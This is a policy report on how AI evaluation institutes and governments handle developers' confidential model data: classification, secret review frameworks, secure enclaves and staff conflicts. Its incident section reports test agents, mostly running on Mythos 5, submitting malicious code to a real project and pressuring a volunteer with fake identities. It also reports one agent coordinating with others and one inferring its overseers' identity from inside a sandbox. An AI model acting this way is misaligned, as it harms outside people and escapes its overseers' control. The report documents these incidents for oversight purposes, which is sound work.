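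American law shows that compulsory data submission and confidentiality don't have to go together. Pesticide makers had to submit their data, yet they lost their guarantee of secrecy in 1978, while partners in cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) join by choice and still get a ban on disclosure. A clear promise of secrecy in the law helps a company whether or not it has to submit its data.

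Compulsion also removes protections that a developer has under a voluntary arrangement, including the right to withhold whatever it would rather not share. Anthropic used that right with Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the UK institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro. Withholding data prevents the institute from leaking it, but also from warning anyone about it.

The UK institute also has to worry that developers will stop cooperating. If it leaked one developer's secrets, it could lose access to every leading company's next model, and much of its reason to exist. That is probably a stronger deterrent than a two-year prison sentence that prosecutors may not be able to use. The EU AI Office would keep its legal powers after a leak, so its protection of secrets depends more on courts, managers and written rules. Those rules are better than the British ones, but the office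 has had its powers for only four months, and nobody outside it knows how well it follows them.

Britain could adopt the EU's rules for protecting developer data without adopting its powers to demand that data. Parliament could pass a short law that limits what the institute may use the data for, requires it to delete the data on time and makes leaking it a crime, while leaving developers free to decide what they share. Developers would have little reason to object. However, the law would not help the institute obtain anything a developer preferred to withhold, such as the memo about coding. The EU's powers are the only ones of the three that might do that.

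## What changes when the data is handled as a national-security matter?

The secrets a developer shares with the US center increasingly reach officials whose main concern is national security. Some testing now happens in classified settings, where the law restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Classification keeps test results away from journalists and rivals, but it also brings them closer to agencies that can act against the developer.

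### From a taskforce to classified tests

The change began under President Biden. In November 2024 the Commerce Department announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the US center chairs. Its first members included the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. The center had access to the models, and the other agencies had expertise in weapons, hacking and disease. The specialists who read the o1 transcripts that year came from two of these agencies.

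When the center became CAISI in June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce gave it the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. But the May 2026 agreements provided for testing in classified environments.

Some classified testing is justified because a tester can't judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct without knowing the correct answer, which is secret. The same goes for checking a model against hacking methods that only intelligence agencies have seen.

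### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 put security agencies in charge of reviewing the most capable models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" with a standard set of tests. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order doesn't mention the US center, but it lists NIST's director among the officials to consult.

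The order directs the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Senator Budd's office reads the order as letting the NSA's director decide when sharing is appropriate, although the wording could mean that the director decides only which models are covered. If Budd's office is right, a developer could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning which tests it had passed.

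The order also called for the voluntary framework on early access. A developer that takes part gives the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which are selected organizations that get the model ahead of the public. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements in several areas:

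- confidentiality and nondisclosure
- cybersecurity
- insider risk, meaning the danger that someone with authorized access steals or leaks the model
- intellectual property
- what the government may use the model for.

These are sensible headings, but the order leaves their content to the framework. The order also gives companies no right they can enforce in court. A developer whose model leaked would still have to rely on a contract or on general laws such as the Trade Secrets Act.

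Officials could question participating companies more closely about model architecture, training data and the results of testers' attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The service, which advises Congress, also warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

Some of the reviewing agencies also want to use the models. Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. In the spring, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organizations a preview of Mythos. One of its concerns was whether the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government, according to *US to evaluate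 upcoming models*. Developers should therefore want a written rule that officials who receive a model for testing may not use it for anything else.

### When can the government classify a company's information?

The general rules on classification come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An official can classify information only if it meets four conditions:

- The official has the authority to classify.
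- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it, or someone else produced it for the government.
- It concerns one of eight subjects, which include intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or economic matters relating to national security.
- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause.

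The second condition protects developers most. A model that a company trained with its own money doesn't become government information when the company lends it for a test. The order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to the information, and no agency originated the model. If a company builds a special version under a government contract, the government has a stronger claim that the version was produced for it.

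When government testers write a report on a model's hacking skills, the government has produced that report and can classify it if it meets the other conditions for classification. Classification could protect findings that Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) may not cover, because Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information, applies no matter who wrote the document.

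Two other laws can make private information secret. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even if a private person worked it out, so a model's correct answer about a nuclear bomb could be a legal problem for its developer. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret.

Much of what a developer hands over will instead be controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is unclassified information, held by the government or on its behalf, that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. One category covers proprietary business information. Officials don't need a clearance to read CUI, and agencies may generally share it for any "lawful government purpose", a much looser test than need to know. A CUI label doesn't exempt a document from FOIA, so the agency still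 needs an exemption such as Exemption 4 to withhold it.

In the earlier example, a developer tells the US center in a memo that AI does 60 percent of the company's research coding. The center would probably treat the memo as CUI, and an official at another agency with a work reason could ask to see it. If the NSA then wrote an assessment of how quickly American companies were automating their research, it could probably classify the assessment. The company could still publish its own figure, but it might never learn what the government had concluded from it.

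### Ninety minutes in June

The government already had substantial power over AI models when Trump signed the order, and the Commerce Department used it ten days later. On June 12, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both models worldwide. The bureau had never before used its export-control authority to control access to an AI model, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy later filed in a lawsuit over the government's AI rules.

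The directive concerned foreign access, but Anthropic suspended access for Americans too. This may be because American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and no company could check the nationality of all its users in 90 minutes.

"Trusted partners" that government agencies had chosen regained access to Mythos 5 first. The agencies did not publish the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them. On June 30 the bureau lifted the controls on both models. In the same month OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its forthcoming models to partners that officials had vetted, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

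The June order's assurance about mandatory licensing did not restrict powers the government had under other laws, including export controls.

The available evidence does not show that test data Anthropic had shared led to the directive. Protect Democracy's complaint doesn't give a cause. The Congressional Research Service describes the affected model as one "showing advanced cyber capabilities" but doesn't explain how officials learned about them. Officials didn't need confidential results to be worried, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos from general release and let a limited group use it to look for security flaws. Transformer reported that the US center's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

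The August framework can't have supplied the data because it didn't exist yet. But a link remains possible because the bureau and the center belong to the same department, and the public doesn't know whether Anthropic's agreement stopped test results from passing between them. Officials could also have relied on tests by other agencies.

### How far does the publication halt reach?

The US center paused at least some of its public reporting in the same month. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who ordered the pause, according to a June 9 Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo. The center was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

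The instruction to stop publishing reports isn't public, and none of the published accounts limits it to reports on American models, though people often describe it that way. Budd's letter refers to findings on frontier models in general. Transformer says the administration stopped the center from publishing "its model assessment reports".

The center's publications since then suggest a narrower halt. In July, the center and the UK institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to a letter to the commerce secretary from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. The center also listed its report on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

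Khanna cites press reports that the center no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration itself had told the center to study these subjects and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

The center still publishes some technical findings about Chinese models, has reportedly dropped findings about their political content, and does not appear to have published an assessment of an American model since June. The last change is smaller than it may seem, because the center's detailed joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from 2024, and the evaluations that Budd's letter cites, from September 2025 and May 2026, were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

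The pause was supposed to last only until agencies had carried out the June order, but it apparently continued into November, three months after the White House finished the framework. Either officials think agencies have not finished carrying out the order, or the stated reason for the pause no longer applies.

### The unpublished framework

The White House showed its AI model evaluation framework to selected companies on August 4, and those at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them. An unnamed official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

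Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the White House. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open-weight models. During the 30-day review, covered models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would join the review.

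Secure storage and access logs are real protections that the order had not specifically required. However, the reports don't say whether the government would hold a copy of the weights or use the model on the developer's machines.

Employees would also have limited access to a model during the review. Axios doesn't specify whose employees, but Protect Democracy, in its memorandum, takes this to mean the developer's staff. If so, the review would restrict internal deployment and could briefly slow a company that uses its newest model for research. The effect might be small, because officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, when their researchers may already have been using the models for months.

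Critics on the left and the right have objected to the secrecy. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules. A smaller developer can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know what triggers one. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

Lawyers and policy analysts also doubt that the system is voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" while noting how extensive a review process it creates. The Center for American Progress goes further in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). A licensing system normally has a legal penalty for releasing a product without a license, and no such penalty is known here. But after June, a company considering a release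 without review would have to consider whether it might receive a directive like the one Anthropic received.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy used FOIA to ask four federal bodies for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the government's legal authority. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse called for in the June order, where the government and AI companies coordinate repairs to software flaws. The group said it did not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days, and Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

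It asked the judge to order a quick response because companies were releasing new models every few weeks or months under rules that outsiders could not examine. In mid-September the two sides agreed to narrow the request. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal.

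The government had to list each record and its reason for withholding it. The 30 records total 60 pages:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government cites Exemption 1 (classified information), Exemption 3 (information that another law keeps secret) and Exemption 5 (internal deliberations and similar privileges).
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, is the record that the government offered on its legal authority. It cites Exemption 5.
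- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release. The government cites Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

The government's case is strongest for the emails. It says the names in them come from confidential customer lists given to the cyber director's office for national security purposes. Customer lists are a standard example of confidential commercial information, and developers should be glad that officials defend them. The emails also show that companies have been sharing more than models and safety documents. The first email is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving companies' customers before they had finished the rules for doing so.

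The case for withholding the framework looks weaker. An official had called it unclassified in August, and staff from several companies had seen it. Officials may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 allows them to classify a document even after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official. Exemption 5 covers communications within and between agencies, so it doesn't fit well with a final policy that officials showed to outside companies.

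The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber-threat information that companies give it. Parts of the framework might contain or describe such information, but it is hard to see how all seven pages could. FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and the government maintains that the framework has no such part.

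Judges usually defer to the government on what would damage national security, so it could still win. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions.

### Fewer outsiders, more insiders

Classification protects the government's test results from outsiders better than the ordinary rules. Leaking national defense information can bring up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, compared with up to one year under the Trade Secrets Act. Journalists are also much less likely to obtain a classified test report than one that NIST has to justify withholding as commercial information.

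But classification can keep results from the developer. The engineers best able to fix a flaw may have no clearance, and many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who generally can't get one. If testers find a flaw using a secret hacking method, they may have to remove so much detail that the warning is of little use. In 2025, OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day because the center could simply describe them.

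Developer data now reaches more of the government. Only people with a clearance and a need to know can read a classified file, but Executive Order 14409 gives at least half a dozen agencies and White House offices a role in the review. Budd welcomes the NSA's part in it, calling the agency's expertise critical, but asks that the center be allowed to keep publishing where possible. This combination is reasonable because the NSA knows things about attackers that the center can't learn elsewhere.

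Security gives the government a good reason to hide the benchmarks, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to fall just below the threshold. Security is a much weaker reason to hide who reviews a model, how long the reviewers keep the data and what they may use it for. Executive Order 14409 made roughly this distinction when it called for a classified benchmarking process but not a classified framework.

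A developer's own test results are the data it has most reason to fear sharing, because a report that a new model is unusually good at hacking, or that AI now does most of the developer's research, may give officials grounds for the next directive. The June case doesn't prove that this has happened, but a cautious lawyer would guard against it anyway. The obvious remedy is a contract clause that bars the government from using test data in export decisions, but no published American agreement contains one. Officials might reasonably refuse such a clause, since it could keep them from using export controls on a model that tests had shown to be dangerous.

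## How is the data kept safe in practice?

The risk of a leak depends more on where the model runs, who controls that computer, and how much material the institute keeps than on a confidentiality clause, which gives the developer grounds for complaint afterwards. The developer can host the model and let the institute send it queries, or give the institute a copy of the weights. Both sides can also put their secrets on a protected computer that neither can inspect.

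### Leaving the model with the developer

When the developer hosts the model, the weights stay with the developer. The risk shifts to the institute, because its prompts reach the developer as readable text. The main safeguard has long been contracts and promises not to log the prompts, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), in which Google DeepMind announces an alternative.

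Prompts can end up in a later model's training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. A government's private questions are harder to leak than a public benchmark, but they may also reveal more, because a prompt about a particular pathogen or hacking method could show a company's engineers which threats worry officials.

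The institute also has to trust the developer that the model it queries is the one that will go on sale, because testers can do little to check this through queries alone. There is no public sign that a developer has given either institute a different model to test.

### Giving the institute the weights

An institute with its own copy of a model's weights can test the model without showing the tests to anyone. It can also study the model's internal activity, alter that activity to see what changes, and repeat a test exactly. The US center can do this with open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that it evaluated in April 2026, according to NIST.

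The center may not run even open-weight models on its own machines. In March 2026 NIST was looking for contractors to host and run them, according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Using a contractor creates little risk of theft when the weights are already public, but with secret weights it would add another company that could lose them.

Developers of closed models have good reason to refuse to share unencrypted weights with outside evaluators. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

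### A computer that neither side can look into

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. An evaluator and a developer can use one for a "double-blind" test, in which the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the prompts. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the steps are:

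1. One party rents a machine with an enclave, usually from a cloud company. Renting it gives that party only one extra power, which is to switch it off.
2. The enclave proves which software it is running. It produces a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
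3. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each side can supply a fake version of its model or test for the other to practice on.
4. Each party sends its secrets to the enclave through an encrypted connection. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends the prompts and the code for the test.
5. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. A party can black out sensitive passages, but software checks that those passages use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
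6. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the agreed results to the agreed recipients. It then shuts down.

OpenMined, the nonprofit that made the software for this procedure, tried an early version in 2024 with the UK institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows from a biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest on proposals, reviews and approvals.

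The first enclave tests in which both the model and the prompts were actually secret took place in August 2026, when two organizations tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's government AI safety institute used private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Neither the American nor the British institute has reported using an enclave to test a proprietary model.

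The evaluators got weaker protection than "double-blind" suggests. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code, because Google found it too difficult to run the model using only open-source components. The evaluators also relied on Google's services to verify the enclave's proof of what software it was running. An enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not conspiring against the user, but here the cloud company also owned the model under test. An institute could reduce its dependence on the developer by insisting on a different cloud company.

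The pilot's model also ran on a single Nvidia chip, whereas the largest models need many machines. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal proprietary details.

An enclave can't protect results after it releases them. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and scored them, so the evaluator then held the kind of material that makes a transcript dangerous. Google couldn't see the answers, so it would learn how a safeguard had failed only if the evaluator told it. Double-blind testing therefore suits a secret benchmark much better than it suits the kind of testing done in 2025, when government testers and company engineers met weekly or even daily to find and fix flaws.

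The US center's agreement with OpenMined is at an earlier stage. Under the CRADA, which NIST announced on March 27, 2026, the two will study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. They plan to use PySyft, the OpenMined software used in both sets of pilots. The center hopes to turn the findings into voluntary standards. No completed test under the agreement appears to be public.

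NIST suggests that the research could help measure AI's effect on workforce productivity. The same approach might work for the memo in which a developer reports that AI does 60 percent of its research coding. The company could put its internal coding records into an enclave, run a program that both sides had approved, and release only the percentage. The institute would then have to protect only one number instead of a file of company records. But the enclave would prove only which program had run, not that the company had supplied all the relevant records or that they were accurate.

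### Three breaches at other agencies

Neither institute appears to have had a publicly known leak of developer data. The best available evidence on how the US government protects company secrets comes from agencies that have held them for much longer.

In 2016 a hacker got into EDGAR, the system through which companies file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies could first send a test file to check that the system would accept the real one, and some put their actual unpublished earnings in it. According to the SEC (2019), the hacker was Oleksandr Ieremenko, a Ukrainian who got around the login controls and took the test files. Traders used them to buy and sell shares ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements, making at least $4.1 million. The SEC reports that in 2021 a court entered a default judgment against Ieremenko and one of the traders.

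The earnings figures were valuable for only a short time, as a new model's test scores are before its launch. The companies could also have avoided the loss by putting invented numbers in the test files.

The second breach involved CISA, the cybersecurity agency that now helps to review frontier models. In January 2024 an intruder broke into the online tool that chemical plants had used to report their holdings and security arrangements. The intruder got in through a remote-access device made by Ivanti, days after CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with weaknesses in that type of product. CISA later told Congress that it had complied quickly with its own order.

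In a letter dated June 20, almost five months after the intrusion, CISA (2024) told the affected companies that the intruder might have reached material including plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. It said its investigation had found no sign that anyone took data, and that the files were encrypted with keys the intruder could not see.

Congress had received a less comforting account in April, in a notice that Grassley (2025), a Republican senator, attached to a letter of complaint. The notice disclosed that copies of the encryption keys were in the same system, though it too said the intruder could not have seen them. It called the system "antiquated" and said that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". The system also held personal details of 506,191 people whom plants had submitted for vetting.

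The letter to companies covered submissions going back to June 2007. Most were years old by the time of the break-in and would not have been at risk if CISA had already deleted them.

The third breach hit the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In February 2025 it discovered that someone had been reading its staff's email through an administrative account. The intruder had access to roughly 150,000 messages dating from May 2023 onward, according to a draft letter to Congress that Fortune (2025) described. Some of the messages contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. The OCC (2025) partly blamed its own "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

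Email is a likely weak point for an AI institute too. A tester who emails a working jailbreak to a colleague has copied it outside whatever secure system the institute built for transcripts.

In all three cases, an agency held secrets it didn't need or stored them somewhere easier to attack than necessary. The easiest protection for an AI institute is therefore to collect less and delete sooner. That is a reason to leave weights and documents with the developer wherever testers can do their work there.

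The comparison is limited because all three agencies are American and each dealt with many companies. An institute that works with a handful of developers has fewer files to guard, but a foreign intelligence service might want one of those files more than a chemical plant's security plan.

Private custodians have security problems too. In March 2026, attackers stole one of the nonprofit METR's access keys for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it increased its security spending anyway.

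### A test that reached real people

Testing can also do harm without a break-in. In July 2026 the UK institute gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, and some of them acted against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure one of the project's volunteers to accept it, according to the institute's own *Incident Report* (2026). A human reviewer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

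The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behavior had begun on July 25.

The agents had internet access without breaking out of their test environment, because the institute had deliberately connected them to match what a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It relied on general security monitoring, which detected the problem only afterwards. The institute acknowledges that this risk had been acceptable with weaker models and that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

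This matters for developer data because an agent that can post on public websites can also publish secrets. One agent in the July test left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Three months earlier, the AI Security Institute had reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of its research. An agent that can learn such details and also reach the internet could cause a leak even if nobody tried to steal the data.

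Companies have made similar mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. In these tests, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The problem comes from testing capable agents with their safeguards off, whoever runs the test.

### What the institutes disclose about their security

After the July incident the UK institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume but acknowledged that work remained. Later that month AISI (2026) said the new arrangements must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves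 as expected, which is a sensible standard.

The institute deserves credit for describing its mistakes in detail. It also said it planned to have METR review the incident independently. But these publications are mainly about what agents might do to the outside world. It is much harder to find a public account of where the institute stores developers' transcripts, how many people can open them, or when it deletes them.

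No comparable account of the US center's security, or of any incident there, appears to be public. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of the defenses would help an attacker. The center could still publish an outside auditor's overall verdict, or report near misses as METR did.

A federal information-security law would require a report to Congress if the center suffered a serious breach. CISA and the OCC reported their breaches under that law, but slowly. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, did not classify the January intrusion as a "major incident" until March 25, 2024, and it sent its first formal notice four days later. A thief who had copied a jailbreak from a similar system would have had two months to use it by then.

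## Who runs and staffs the institutes, and where do they go next?

Testers remember what they read in an institute's transcripts, even if the institute keeps the transcripts secure. Many of the people best qualified to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one, or could easily get a job there. Only a handful of companies can afford to train such models, and they publish little about how the newest ones work, so engineers mostly learn to build them by working at those companies.

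In December 2025, the US center sought software engineers, AI research engineers and AI research scientists through a NIST recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. An AI developer would advertise for much the same roles. One of the center's two offices is in downtown San Francisco, the city where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

Hiring from such a small pool creates three risks. A tester may go easy on a former employer out of loyalty, or on a company they hope to work for. A tester who has studied several companies' safeguards may take that knowledge to a competitor. And the institute may lose skilled people faster than it can replace them, which would leave it holding data that nobody there can interpret.

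The second risk is that officials can pass on confidential information from memory, without stealing any files. For example, an official might read the memo in which a developer tells the US center that AI does 60 percent of its research coding, and then join a rival. The figure is easy to remember, and the rival's managers would learn a lot just from hearing whether they are ahead or behind.

### Moves in both directions

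Neither institute appears to publish figures on where its staff come from or where they go next, so the evidence consists of individual cases. None of the moves described here is evidence of misconduct.

The US center needed the companies' expertise for testing, judging by its first leadership team. The U.S. Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, from April 2024, names seven leaders. The five new ones included a Stanford political scientist, a former manager of defense and intelligence research programs, and an administrator from elsewhere in the department. Only Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety, whose job was to design and conduct the tests, had worked at a leading developer. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and later started the evaluation project that became METR.

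Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, moved from government to a developer. She oversaw the 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and left in February 2025, about two weeks after the change of president, according to Insurance Journal (2025). An undated biography, Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, lists her as Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments. Nothing public suggests that she favored Anthropic, and the center announced both agreements on the same day. But OpenAI could reasonably want to know what rules now apply to anything she learned about its models.

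The UK institute has recruited from AI companies since it began. In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce that became the institute. It announced that he had agreed to steps including the sale of his personal holdings in companies building foundation models. Geoffrey Irving, who became the institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, a researcher, worked at Anthropic before joining the institute and at OpenAI afterwards. The institute tests both companies' models.

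Politicians also take jobs with AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who announced the institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. The committee that vetted such jobs at the time advised him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he had left office.

### Two directors in three months

The UK institute's leadership has been fairly stable, but the US center's has not. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall.

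Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department was still processing his appointment when it chose Fall, and that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post report that Burns began work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. An Associated Press story in ABC News also describes a director "hired and then fired within days".

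The White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, according to the Post's report, cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Anthropic was then fighting the administration in court over its dispute with the Pentagon. According to Slashdot's summary, some senior White House figures had not heard about the choice of Burns in advance.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. He called Burns's removal "a dumb but predictable own goal". Any developer's researcher considering the post now has to wonder whether they could be removed too.

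Fall had no obvious ties to an AI developer. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He resigned in July after about three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a Commerce official said the appointment was interim from the start. The department's April statement called Fall the "next Director" and, at least as Mitchell quotes it, mentioned no time limit.

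Arvind Raman, NIST's director, then took over as acting head. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation two weeks earlier, on July 6. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none when the Associated Press covered it on November 8.

The Senate confirmed Raman for the NIST job, which gives him more standing in Washington than Fall had. But he also has the rest of NIST to run.

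### Who does the center answer to?

The center formally reports to NIST's director, who reports to the commerce secretary. On October 12, Reuters relayed a story in The Information about a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The report did not include the officials' names or a date for the move.

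A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the administration's decisions on AI. The plan may have formalized an older arrangement. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center.

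The Associated Press's November account of informal reporting to a White House office relies on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It doesn't establish whether the three officials have moved or whether the formal chain of command has changed.

Critics fear softer findings, and they also fear that the White House will politicize judgments on subjects such as cybersecurity and bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group, told the Associated Press that she hopes to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Defenders hope the change will raise the center's standing and perhaps its budget.

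The defenders have a point, because the center seems to have had little influence when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June. Britain also has a precedent for technical staff working close to a head of government. In 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made Leung his AI adviser while she remained the UK institute's chief technology officer.

But Cairncross was reportedly one of the officials who ordered the pause in the center's public reports, and his office reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from the UK institute. Testers who report to him might hesitate to send him unwelcome findings, since he would decide what happens to them. Coordination can be improved without having testers report to him.

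If an official named in a developer's nondisclosure agreement starts reporting to the White House, the developer should ask whether the official may still open its files and whether the official's new boss may see them too.

### American rules on conflicts of interest

18 U.S.C. § 208 makes it a crime for federal employees to participate personally and substantially in a matter that would affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. The ban also covers matters that would affect the financial interests of a company with which the employee is negotiating for a job, so a tester who is interviewing at OpenAI has to stop working on OpenAI's models.

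A tester who has kept shares in Anthropic needs a waiver or an exemption to test Anthropic's models. The tester may also need one to test a close rival's model if the result would directly affect the value of those shares. A deliberate violation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

A government ethics regulation normally keeps new officials out of matters involving a company they left within the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The agency can authorize an exception.

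Under that regulation, Burns would probably have had to step aside from Anthropic's tests for his first year. Such recusal is the ordinary remedy for a conflict of interest, but it would have been awkward at a center that deals with only a few major developers. That is the best argument for choosing someone else, but the reported objection concerned Anthropic's quarrel with the administration.

The main law on what officials do after leaving is 18 U.S.C. § 207. It restricts attempts to influence the government on behalf of someone else:

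- Former officials may never contact the government about a specific matter, such as a contract or investigation, that involved particular parties and that they worked on personally and substantially.
- For two years, the ban also covers specific matters that were under their official responsibility during their last year in government.
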